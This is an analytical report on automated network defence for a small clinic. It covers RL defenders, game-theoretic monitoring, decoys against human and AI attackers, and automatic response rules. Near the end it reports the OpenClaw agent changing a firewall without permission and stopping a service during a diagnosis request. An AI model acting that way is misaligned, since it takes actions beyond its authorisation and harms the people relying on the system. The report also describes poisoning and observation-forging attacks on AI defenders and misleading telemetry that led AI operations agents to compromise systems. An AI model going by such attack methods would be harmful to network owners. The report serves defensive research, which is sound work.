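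McFadden and colleagues showed why the training faults matter by training agents on CAGE 2 with PPO's default settings and with three variations, each of which changed one setting. They ran each version 20 times. Changing a single setting drastically changed the final score, so a paper that omits its settings is hard to check. At 500,000 steps, one version ranked second of the four when judged by its better runs, but lower when judged by its average. Two versions were still improving when training ended at 2.5 million steps. A researcher who trained one agent per version and stopped early could easily have picked the wrong version.

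The fault about gains is also a useful warning for buyers. In a separate experiment on disguising malware, an agent that chose actions at random did nearly as well as the trained ones because the actions themselves were powerful. The clinic could ask a vendor how its defender compares with one that picks at random from the same actions, and with a short list of fixed rules.

Many of the same researchers worked on the review, the reward study, the contest winner and the workshop paper, and several work at the Alan Turing Institute. They know these simulators better than almost anyone, and they criticise work in their own field, but the findings would be stronger if an independent team replicated them.

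### The gap between simulation and a real network

A policy can exploit mistakes in a simulator as easily as weaknesses in an attacker. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reported several bugs in CAGE 2, found after many researchers had used it. The simulator treated one kind of decoy as another. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and on some machines the defender often could not see that the attacker had broken in. An agent trained on that version may have learned to neglect machines whose loss carried no penalty. Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version and MiniCAGE, a rewrite that runs up to 1,000 times faster. The 2026 experiments used MiniCAGE.

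A simulator can still be unrealistic after its bugs are fixed. Hicks and colleagues held a workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments, and split the gap between simulated and real defence into two.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. If a simulator has no ordinary users, an agent can learn to restore machines constantly because doing so interrupts nobody's work. At the clinic, the same policy would repeatedly log the receptionist out.

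The modelling gap comes from how engineers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. It would remain even if the clinic trained its agent on a perfect copy of its own network. For example, engineers might give the agent a bit for each machine that shows whether it is compromised. The simulator has this information, but no product at the clinic can provide it. Workshop participants called such inputs "magic" observations. Many simulators also count every action as one step, although disabling an account takes a second and reinstalling a desktop may take an hour. Simulations tend to end after a fixed number of steps, commonly 100 in these experiments, whereas a spy may wait for months.

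Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a small version of the problem and checking it against real software before adding detail. They also want observations to come from actual detection tools, attackers to vary their strategies, and the simulator to block actions that would be impossible in practice. This is sensible advice from experienced people, though the workshop did not test how much each measure helps.

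Researchers have made some progress in moving agents out of simulators. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defence programme had some success transferring an agent from a simulator to a real system, but that this took a great deal of engineering. Miles's *AI vs. AI* describes a project in which a simulator and a more realistic test network share a set of actions based on real security tools. Training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system, and the team made its first successful transfer to the test network.

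Another project in Miles studied how agents defend networks with unfamiliar layouts. Researchers had the language model GPT-4 write 80 imaginary networks averaging 24 computers each. Agents that trained on more of these networks defended unseen ones better. This is encouraging for a vendor with many customers, although the clinic's network is about eight times as large as the average network in the project.

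### Attacks on the policy

An intruder can also attack the learning process. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment with two kinds of agent trained to protect a critical server on a network of 32 machines. The agents could isolate and patch machines, reconnect them or move the server. Without interference, one kind kept 21 machines safe and connected to the server, and the other kept 20.

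The researchers then poisoned the training in two ways. When they reversed the sign of up to 5 per cent of the rewards, so that some good actions looked bad, the agents learned more slowly but still found the best policy. False observations did much more damage. At each step, the attacker made one infected machine look clean and one clean machine look infected. It tried every machine and chose the pair that made the agent least likely to take its best action. The average number of machines saved fell to 3.3 for one kind of agent and 4.9 for the other.

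That attacker had full access to the agent and could falsify any machine's status, which few intruders could do. But when Han and colleagues limited the attacker to falsifying the status of four particular machines, the agents still saved less than half as many machines as they had without an attack. Attackers who had no access to the real agent and trained a substitute did almost as well, so keeping the model secret offers limited protection.

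A year later, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, let the attacker see only a third or half of a network of 100 machines. Under the strongest attack, the agent still lost the critical server in almost every run. The countermeasure from 2018 did not work well on this network, so the team tried to reverse the attack. At each step, their software looked for the changes to the reported statuses that would most restore the agent's confidence in its best action, and trained the agent on the corrected report. The agent then lost the server in less than 30 per cent of runs on average, but training was much slower. That risk would still be too high for a clinic's records server, but the method helped even when the researchers guessed wrongly how many reports were false.

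Both experiments assumed that the agent keeps learning on the network under attack and that its detector catches 90 per cent of infections. The 2018 version also assumed no false alarms, but the clinic's detector produces about a thousand a day. The clinic could avoid this kind of poisoning by buying a policy whose learning ends before installation. It would then depend on the vendor to retrain the policy as attackers change and to protect its training from tampering.

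Freezing the policy doesn't protect what it observes. An intruder who controls desktop 47 can still make that machine look healthy, or make another look infected. Han and colleagues describe earlier attacks on other trained agents. Some disturbed only the most vulnerable steps, and others steered an agent through a series of actions to a state the attacker had chosen. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on such agents: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. The survey covers reinforcement learning in general, including self-driving cars and manufacturing.

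An attacker may not need to falsify anything if the policy has a blind spot. Miles describes work at BAE Systems in which researchers trained new attackers to search for blind spots, trained defenders to resist them, and combined the defenders using game theory. They measured exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best ones the search can find against that defender. On CAGE 2, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. The negative value means the search found no attack better than the current ones. A more capable search might still find one, and attackers can now use much stronger AI than the agents in that test.

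### Learned policies and language models

A language-model agent can also choose responses, but it is built differently from a learned policy and so has different strengths and weaknesses. A fair comparison would have to give both the same network, alerts and permitted actions.

| | Learned policy | Language-model responder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Far less than a millisecond per choice | Often several seconds, with a charge for each token |
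| Explanation | A probability for each action | Written reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| Transfer | Often needs retraining for a new network | Can read a description of the new network |
| Manipulation | False observations, poisoned training, blind spots | False observations and hostile text |

The policy in McFadden and colleagues' experiments has only about 13,000 learned parameters, so an ordinary laptop can run it almost instantly. That speed would matter against malware that spreads in seconds. It matters less for the clinic's usual workload of a thousand alerts a day, because a language model could handle one alert every 86 seconds on average.

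A language model's written explanation is easier for the technician to read, but also easier to trust too much. Engineers can learn what a policy does by running it through thousands of simulated attacks. Using this method, Bates and colleagues found that agents trained with a sparse reward made about 63 of their 66 restorations per attack on user machines, while agents trained with the dense reward mostly restored enterprise machines. Such results describe the policy's usual behaviour well, but they don't explain why the defender isolated desktop 47 last night.

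The language model's biggest advantage is probably that it transfers to new networks. A policy that expects four bits for each of 13 machines can't accept a fourteenth machine. Engineers can use graph neural networks, which accept computer networks of different shapes, but the agent has still learned only from its simulator. A language model has been trained on text about real products, so it can make a reasonable start at the clinic on the first day. Hicks and colleagues see an advantage in reinforcement learning too, since an agent that doesn't depend on human knowledge may find defences that people have missed.

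Like a classifier that takes only numbers, a learned policy can't follow instructions written in a log. A forged alert can still mislead it, and it can't detect that the alert contradicts the maintenance schedule unless the schedule is among its inputs. A language model could check the schedule. But if engineers had a language model read the logs and fill in the policy's 52 bits, an intruder whose text deceived the language model would control the policy's input.

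## Games and decoys against attackers who adapt

A vendor may install the same trained defender at hundreds of clinics. An attacker who gets one copy can learn how it responds to each alert and plan around those responses. Retraining helps only until the attacker studies the new version. Another remedy, from game theory, is to choose a plan that still works when the attacker knows it.

### Two servers and one monitor

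Suppose the clinic can intensively monitor only one server each night. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker on the records server and 4 on the billing server. The attacker gains nothing by attacking the monitored server. If the defender always monitors the records server, the attacker will notice, attack the billing server and gain 4.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it watches the records server with probability p, the attacker expects to gain

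10(1 − p) from the records server, or

4p from the billing server.

The attacker will pick the server with the larger expected gain, so the defender should make the two gains equal. Setting 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 10/14, or about 0.71, and the attacker then expects to gain about 2.9 from either server.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other learns it before replying. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) describes a security version in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities for how it will use its limited resources, and the attacker chooses the best reply.

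*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that randomising helps only if the attacker doesn't know tonight's choice, though they may know the odds. An intruder who could read the clinic's monitoring schedule would always attack whichever server was unmonitored and expect a payoff of 0.71 × 4 + 0.29 × 10 ≈ 5.7, which is more than if the defender never randomised.

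How often the defender should watch each server also depends on what the attacker wants. A defender that wrongly assumes the two servers are equally valuable will watch each half the time. The attacker then goes for the records server and has an expected gain of 5 instead of 2.9, so the mistake raises the clinic's expected loss by 2.1 per attack.

### Wrong payoffs, odd attackers and missing moves

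Small errors in estimating the payoffs do little harm. If the records are really worth 12 to the attacker, watching them with probability 0.71 concedes 3.4, compared with 3 under the best possible plan.

An irrational attacker is no threat to this plan, because neither server yields more than 2.9 on average, whatever the attacker's reasons for choosing it. That changes if the clinic's losses differ from the attacker's gains. Suppose the clinic loses 10 if the records are taken but only 1 if the billing data is taken. At p = 0.71 the attacker has no preference between the servers, but the clinic expects to lose 2.9 if the attacker picks the records and 0.7 if the attacker picks the billing data. The standard theory assumes that an attacker with no preference picks the server that is better for the defender.

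Watching the records server 75 per cent of the time would be safer. The attacker would then expect to gain 3 from billing and 2.5 from the records, and the clinic's expected loss would be only 0.75. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) simulated random games with five targets and attackers who had seen only a limited number of the defender's choices. The exact Stackelberg plan was usually unstable in this way, while a slightly adjusted plan came close to the ideal result.

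The adjustment doesn't help against an attacker who wants the records regardless of the odds, and the clinic would lose 2.5 per attack. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) calls such attackers stubborn and shows that the defender can no longer steer them.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes an experiment in which people played the attacker after seeing only part of the defender's strategy. The defender did best when it allowed for the attackers' anchoring bias, here a tendency to assume that all the defender's options were about equally likely. The paper also proves that in many security games the Stackelberg plan, which is designed for an attacker who observes the defender's strategy, is also a sound choice against one who has observed nothing, so the defender doesn't always need to know whether the attacker has been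 watching.

Leaving out one of the attacker's moves can be worse than misjudging a payoff. Suppose an extortionist can forge evidence that makes the defender isolate the records server. The forgery is worth 6 to the extortionist and works only on nights when the defender is watching that server. If the defender watches it with probability p = 0.71, the extortionist's expected gain is 4.3, but a defender who left out the forgery would calculate only 2.9. Once the engineer adds the move, the best probability falls to 0.625 and the extortionist's expected gain to 3.75.

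### Opponents who learn

Attackers can learn from experience the odds that a defender will choose each option. One method is fictitious play, in which a player assumes that an opponent will keep choosing each option as often as in the past. An attack framework that encounters the same vendor's defender at fifty clinics could collect that history quickly. The history would help a lot against a predictable policy but not at all against the randomised plan for the two servers, which is designed for an attacker who already knows the odds.

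The defender can learn too, as it did in the simulated games of intrusion response, where both sides could see the whole network. A defender that uses deception also has to reason about an attacker whose picture of the network is wrong, which game theorists call a hypergame. Major, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, suggest modelling deception this way. They also propose a system that changes its deceptions as it watches the attacker, because attackers can learn to avoid a fixed set, but they had not yet built it.

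*AgentSnare* (2026) builds something similar for AI attackers. When an intruding agent looks in a part of the decoy system that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates suitable files or database records. Ordinary software then stores them, so the agent finds the same contents if it looks again.

### Decoys as alarms and experiments

A decoy is a fake machine, file or credential that the clinic's staff have no reason to use. If someone does use one, that is much stronger evidence of an intruder than an alert from the detector, which raises a thousand false alerts a day. Decoys also waste an intruder's time.

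Decoys can also serve as an experiment, because an intruder's choice between them reveals a preference. The clinic could plant a false medical file for the government minister, a false backup server and a false account for renting computing power. A spy would probably open the first, an extortionist the second and a cryptocurrency miner the third. But an AI agent told to search everything may open all three, and then only the order in which it opened them might reveal anything.

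Decoys can identify an attacker's software more reliably. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that release worthless credentials only after the visitor completes a task, such as writing a record of the change it wants to make. Models word these records differently, which helps identify the model. The services also test the harness, the software that carries out a model's commands. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so the agent later tries to log in with the masked version.

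The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time, and the right harness out of four 92 per cent of the time. Even when the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing helped to identify them. The clinic could use the method to link two intrusions by the same software, though it would learn little about the intruder's goal.

### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on how decoys affect people comes from an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them. *The Tularosa Study* describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 participants. Each participant spent a day alone attacking a copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half the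 copies also had 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but resisted every attack. Some participants also read a warning that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

One measure of progress was how often participants used EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines. The researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it. They later ran the recorded traffic through an intrusion detection system and counted the alerts.

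| Group | People | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 |

Participants facing decoys named an average of 23 real machines in their commands, compared with 32 for those without decoys. Thirteen people stole valuable files from networks without decoys and six from networks with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, which is probably the most useful result for a defender.

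Participants warned about possible deception touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't warned, apparently because they went looking for deception. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Unwarned participants often blamed themselves or their tools and repeated attacks that could never work. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

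A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some people blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. The clinic therefore can't rely on a warning alone.

The decoys may have worked mainly by adding targets. About 52 per cent of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy, close to what random choice would produce on a network that is half decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also ran many comparisons and left out those that were not significant, so some of the smaller effects could be chance. A criminal with weeks to spare and a reason to stay hidden might also take more care than a tester with one day.

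### Attackers' biases and the ReSCIND programme

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, wants to exploit attackers' psychology more deliberately. Its ReSCIND programme pays teams to measure attackers' biases, trigger them and automate the resulting defences. The *ReSCIND BAA* gives a planned duration of 45 months from about November 2023.

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report on two-day exercises they ran with 61 skilled participants on a simulated business network. They planted "triggers", each designed for a particular bias. For base-rate neglect, they gave ordinary accounts names that suggested administrator rights. For loss aversion, they left notes, supposedly from an earlier intruder, with passwords that offered a quick but risky shortcut.

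In the second experiment, participants without triggers aimed 68 per cent of their commands at the 13 machines on the true attack path, compared with 50 per cent for those with triggers. The trigger group also set off more alerts on one important machine. The notes had a particularly large effect, but the misleading account names did not clearly change how people used those accounts. Most participants never got past the second of 12 levels, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who get further.

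Beltz and colleagues show that the triggers distracted attackers, but it is less clear that they did so by exploiting biases, since a careful, unbiased attacker might also try a password found in someone's notes. Separating the two explanations would require a third group facing ordinary decoys with no psychological design. GrammaTech, which led another ReSCIND team, warns in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that general psychological principles may not all apply in cyberspace.

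### Decoys against AI attackers

An early test gave promising but limited results. *Perry* (2025) set Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attack a network ten times under each of four conditions. The model stole data in two of the ten runs without decoys and in none of the runs with any of three decoy strategies. That difference could easily be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why about 90 per cent of the model's commands went to decoys.

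The security company Horizon3.ai then tested 21 models with questionnaires. According to its *Proactive Security Virtual Summit*, the models fell for traps 78.5 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the 47 people in an earlier experiment, *Honeyquest* (2024). When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked about 73 per cent of the time. Questionnaire answers have no consequences, so models may be more careful in a real attack, where a wrong choice can end the attack.

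Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested real attacks on vulnerable web applications that November. Before each attack, a language model read the application's source code and planned false pages and credentials. A program called a router then watched the traffic. Once a visitor used a decoy or attacked a part the model had marked as risky, the router sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

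| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with decoys and router | Attack worked on the copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

This evidence is unusually relevant because criminals used the ARTEX framework in the autumn of 2026. The last column shows that the defence often diverted the attack somewhere harmless without stopping it. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including runs with a more elaborate version of the defence. In those 30 runs, its operator would have received false information. Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs.

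However, Roh and colleagues did not test a router that blocked the visitors it identified. Blocking might have protected the applications just as well, though an attacker who knows about the block can change address and try again. The router's task was also easy because all the attacker's requests arrived through one channel. An attacker who kept changing address would look like a new visitor each time.

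*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared fixing a known flaw with replacing it with a decoy, the comparison that matters most to a clinic with such a flaw. A small language model attacked a mock records service that leaked a real access key, and stole the records in 20 of 20 sessions. Fixing the leak reduced the thefts to zero. Leaking a false key instead did the same, and also let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an exploratory test with another small model, decoys placed beside the real leak had no effect, because the model took the real key and never looked at them.

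The two studies are fairly compatible. In Ghifiardi's experiment, all the prevention came from fixing the flaw, whereas Roh and colleagues left the flaws open to represent ones the owner doesn't know about or can't patch in time. The clinic should fix the flaws it can find and put decoys where an intruder is likely to look for the rest.

### Whether findings on people carry over

Decoys seem to waste the effort of both people and AI agents, since both have to explore a network to learn about it. But people and agents may persist for different reasons. Major and colleagues note that red-teamers who believed deception was in use were more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration. A defence that relies on discouraging attackers may have no effect on software that can keep retrying.

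Defenders can also exploit the weaknesses of AI agents. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky take advantage of models' limited memory and the way models split text into tokens, and trap agents in endless loops. These tricks could stop working with the next model, whereas human biases change slowly.

Knowing about the deception may also affect human and AI attackers differently. The Tularosa warning slowed people down, but in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI agents given detailed instructions for recognising honeypots correctly identified 97 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent for agents without the instructions. The instructed agents mistook the real service for a fake only 0.7 per cent of the time. Both groups collected almost the same evidence, and the instructions mainly helped the agents interpret it.

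The studies may differ mainly in what the attackers knew. The red-teamers were told only that deception was possible, while Cordeiro's agents received a guide to the telltale signs of widely used products. Roh's attackers were closer to the red-teamers, because they were told to distrust convenient shortcuts but given no description of any particular decoy, and the defence still worked. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and agents the same guide on the same network. Until they do, the clinic should assume that its decoys will fool AI attackers only while the decoys' telltale signs stay unpublished, since one operator's good instructions can spread to every copy of an attack tool.

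### Maintenance and mistakes

Decoys need upkeep, because neglected ones are easier to recognise and may have flaws themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet, which found that 27 per cent had not been updated in the previous 31 months. They also found ways to disable one honeypot and to corrupt what another reported, so an attacker who recognises a decoy can sabotage it as well as avoid it.

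False alarms may become more common as organisations adopt AI assistants. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key but used a false one it found instead, and lost its access. If the clinic's scheduling assistant did the same, the defender would have to treat it as an intruder or ignore its best alarm. Cutting off access for only 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's system did, would limit the harm.

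Redirecting visitors also risks trapping legitimate users in the decoy. Roh's router never returned anyone to the real application, so a patient it mistook for an attacker could book an appointment on the copy and arrive to find that the clinic had no record of it. The router correctly identified the harmless visitor in the tests, but that visitor was a program that only followed links.

### Feeding the defender false preferences

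If a defender learns from an attacker's choices, the attacker has a reason to fake them. Suppose the clinic faces either an attacker who values the records server at 10 and the billing server at 4, or one with those values swapped. The table shows what each attacker expects to gain.

| Probability of watching the records server | Attacker who prefers records | Attacker who prefers billing |
|---|---|---|
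| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

If the defender is rightly 90 per cent sure that the attacker wants the records, choosing 0.71 gives the attacker an average of 0.9 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 7.1 ≈ 3.3, much better for the defender than 5. But an attacker who wants the billing server can open a few decoy patient files first and gain 7.1 if the defender is fooled.

The clinic can limit the damage by restricting how far its defender may shift. A limit of 0.60 gives up some of the benefit when the inference is right, but an attacker who bluffs successfully then gains 6.0 instead of 7.1. The clinic can also discourage bluffing by having the defender isolate any machine that touches a decoy, so that the attacker loses a foothold with each false clue. That would deter a spy with a single stolen password more than a criminal whose agents have already taken over thirty desktops.

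## Carrying out responses: permissions, mistakes and provoked shutdowns

After the clinic's defender decides to isolate desktop 47, it must send commands to other systems, and those commands can fail, arrive late or reach the wrong machine.

### From a decision to a change on the network

The defender first needs a credential that the management software accepts. A credential that works for one kind of command on one machine and expires within minutes is safer than a permanent administrator's password, which an intruder could copy and use for months. The defender then sends its command through an interface, the set of requests that the management software accepts. The US Army calls the systems that carry out such commands policy enforcement points. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army wants its own defender to create or update a service ticket for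 every action, so that people can check afterwards what the software did.

Before isolating desktop 47 or disabling the receptionist's account, the defender should save the existing settings so that someone can restore them. When it isolates the desktop, it should leave a connection to the management server open. Otherwise it can't reconnect the machine remotely, and the technician has to walk to reception. It should disable the account at about the same time, because an intruder who loses the desktop can try the same password elsewhere.

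The defender then has to check that the isolation worked. It can't rely on desktop 47's own report, because the intruder may control it, so another machine should try to contact the desktop. *Understanding IDS Active Response Mechanisms* (Larsen and Haile, 2002) describes how an unchecked response can fail. Many intrusion detection systems of the time stopped an attack by sending both computers a forged message that ended their connection. The message worked only if it carried the right sequence number. An attacker could make that number out of date by sending one more harmless packet before the message arrived, and the target would then ignore the message. The attack continued while the detection system treated the connection as closed.

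### When to act without approval

A simple rule can tell the defender when to act without asking anyone. Let p be the probability of a real attack, D the loss that acting now would avert, and C the cost of a wrongful action. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the action is wrongful with probability 1 − p. Holding back has an expected cost of pD. The defender should therefore act when

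pD > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + D).

Suppose that wrongly isolating the records server costs the clinic $20,000 in cancelled appointments and extra work, and that isolating it during a real attack averts a loss of $200,000. The threshold is

20,000 / 220,000 ≈ 0.09.

The defender should isolate the server once the chance of a real attack passes 9 per cent, although at that level it would be wrong about ten times for every time it was right. A single alert from the clinic's detector has only a 2 per cent chance of being real, so it does not justify isolation. The rule also applies to whole incidents, because twenty alerts may come from one attack and isolating the server averts the loss from that attack only once.

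D, the damage averted by acting immediately, depends on what would happen otherwise. If the technician can check the evidence within ten minutes, and an intruder would do $10,000 of damage in that time, acting immediately averts only $10,000 and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. With nobody on call, it falls back to 9 per cent. Paying a technician to be on call at night therefore makes the defender less likely to shut the server down by mistake.

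DefenseScoop reports that the Army wants administrators to be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that trigger each level of response. The formula is one way to choose these thresholds, but a model's confidence score is not necessarily p. If only 60 per cent of the incidents that a detector scores at 0.95 are real attacks, the clinic should use 0.60 for p.

### How forged evidence defeats the rule

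The rule works if false alarms happen by chance. Suppose that evidence strong enough to justify isolating the server appears five times a year, once because of a real attack and four times for innocent reasons, so p is 20 per cent. Isolating the server every time prevents $200,000 in losses and wastes $80,000, for a net gain of $120,000.

Suppose an extortionist learns to forge the same evidence. Each forgery causes $20,000 of damage, so six in a year cancel the whole gain. At the attack tree's invented price of $1,500 each, they would cost the extortionist $9,000. This is why p has to be the probability of an attack that isolating the server would stop, and not of any attack at all. The extortionist is a real intruder, so the defender may be right that someone is attacking the network even when isolating the server does only harm.

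With six forgeries, one incident in eleven is a real attack on the server, which puts p exactly at the threshold. After a seventh, a defender following the rule ignores this kind of evidence, even when the attack is real. The extortionist benefits whether the server is shut down or the clinic stops trusting its defender, and moving the threshold only changes which of these happens. To get out of this trap, the clinic has to make the evidence harder to forge or reduce the harm from a wrongful action.

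### Forged addresses and blocked services

Attackers could turn automatic responses against a network long before defenders used language models. NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, an early guide, explains that these systems usually can't block a particular person, so they block the internet address an attack appears to come from. But the sender writes that address on each packet, so an attacker can write someone else's and get them blocked.

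Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, explained how an attacker can trick a system into blocking parts of the network it protects. The attacker sends malicious-looking packets that appear to come from the network's own DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses. The system blocks those servers, and people can no longer reach most websites. The trick works with many attacks because the attacker never needs to see a reply. A system that could only close individual connections would do limited harm, but one that could rewrite a router's filters might cut off essential services.

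According to Larsen and Haile, by 2002 a forged scan was enough to make most of these systems block an address. Attackers impersonated popular sites such as eBay, and when the systems blocked those sites, users flooded the administrator with complaints. The administrator usually switched automatic blocking off, so the attackers had disabled the defence without breaking into it. Larsen and Haile give no figures for how often this happened, and neither do Ptacek and Newsham, who tested four commercial products for other weaknesses.

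Blocking an address only for traffic within an established connection gives partial protection against forged addresses. Many internet connections begin with a three-message handshake, which an attacker using a forged address normally can't complete because the second message goes to the address's real owner. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* advised administrators to follow this rule and to keep blocks short. Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers could still exploit mistakes in how a system tracked handshakes.

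The handshake doesn't help when an intruder controls desktop 47 and writes false logs there, because the desktop's address is genuine. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led AI operations agents to compromise the systems they managed. Software that cleaned the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attack without reducing normal performance.

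*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends independent measurements, like those in the clinic's confirmation rule. For example, the defender could check how many files on the storage system changed in the past minute. Encrypting the records would change thousands of files. To forge that evidence, the extortionist would need to alter files on the server itself, which is much harder than writing a false log on a desktop.

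### The CrowdStrike outage

A privileged security tool can also shut machines down with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's security product Falcon uses a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules for Falcon. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

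CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new rule that required Falcon to inspect a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing input, Falcon read memory outside the list and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February. Tests had missed it because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read that field. A program that checked the new rules also treated all 21 inputs as present. A staged rollout could have exposed the fault on a few machines first, but the company had none for these updates.

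This was an accident, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that attackers could not have exploited the bug. The faulty rules were separate from Falcon's AI models, so AI did not cause the accident. The incident is still good evidence of how far one faulty tool can spread harm when it has deep access to millions of machines and they all receive the same update. Someone who gained control of such an update channel could presumably do at least as much damage on purpose.

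The outage also shows that crashed machines can't always be repaired remotely. Falcon's driver loads early to catch malware that starts before most other programs, and a machine that crashes that early may not stay on long enough to receive a correction. Ten days after the outage, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike has since added a check for missing inputs, introduced staged updates with a pause between groups, and let customers choose when and where to install them. The clinic could update a few desktops one day and the records server the next.

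A language-model agent can cause an outage through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. In a case that Deng and colleagues describe, which involved no attacker, someone asked the OpenClaw agent for a basic security diagnosis. The agent changed the firewall without permission and stopped a service, which made the whole system inaccessible.

### PocketAgents and a fixed list of actions

Engineers can restrict a language model to a list of approved actions. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a defender built this way. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest lists the actions the agent may request and limits its searches, the prompt explains how to investigate, and the context file describes the network, such as which services normally send large amounts of data. The model can search telemetry but can't run commands. It must end with a report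 in a fixed format that names a target and states whether it has confirmed an attack. Ordinary software carries out the requested action only if the report is in the right format and the action is on the manifest's list.

Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small simulated company network. One looked for traffic to an attacker's control server, and the other for stolen data leaving the network. The only action either agent could request was blocking a network destination. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in 2021.

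| Model | Contained the attack | Failed the format check | Took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All 18 trials | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole nothing. The software blocked the attacker between 26 and 76 seconds after first contacting the model, not counting the time taken to detect the attack. In each of the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In one of the format failures, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the software did nothing. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but Barbieri and colleagues point out that the model might have changed its conclusion after writing it. Current models follow formats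 much more reliably, so such failures should become rare.

Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 trials, but half never reached an agent because the companies hosting the models rejected the requests. Two model names no longer worked, and a third model did not accept one of the software's settings. The researchers reasonably left these trials out of their results, but the same failure could easily recur and would leave a clinic with no defender, so a clinic should send its model a test alert every day.

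The experiment shows that a model's conclusion can lead to a narrow, permitted action in about a minute, with a record of why any attempt failed. In one trial, the attacker's traffic went to the same address as legitimate monitoring traffic, and the system blocked only the attacker's port. But every trial included an attack, so the results don't measure how often the agents would block something harmless. The trials also repeated a single attack scenario and left out prompt injection and corrupted logs. No comparison group ran without the format check, so the trials can't show that the check improved the models' decisions.

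Barbieri and colleagues plan another check that would reject any target that doesn't appear in the telemetry the agent has seen. All 13 blocks would have passed it. The check would catch a target the model had invented, but it wouldn't stop the clinic's extortionist, because a forged log about the records server would put that server in the telemetry.

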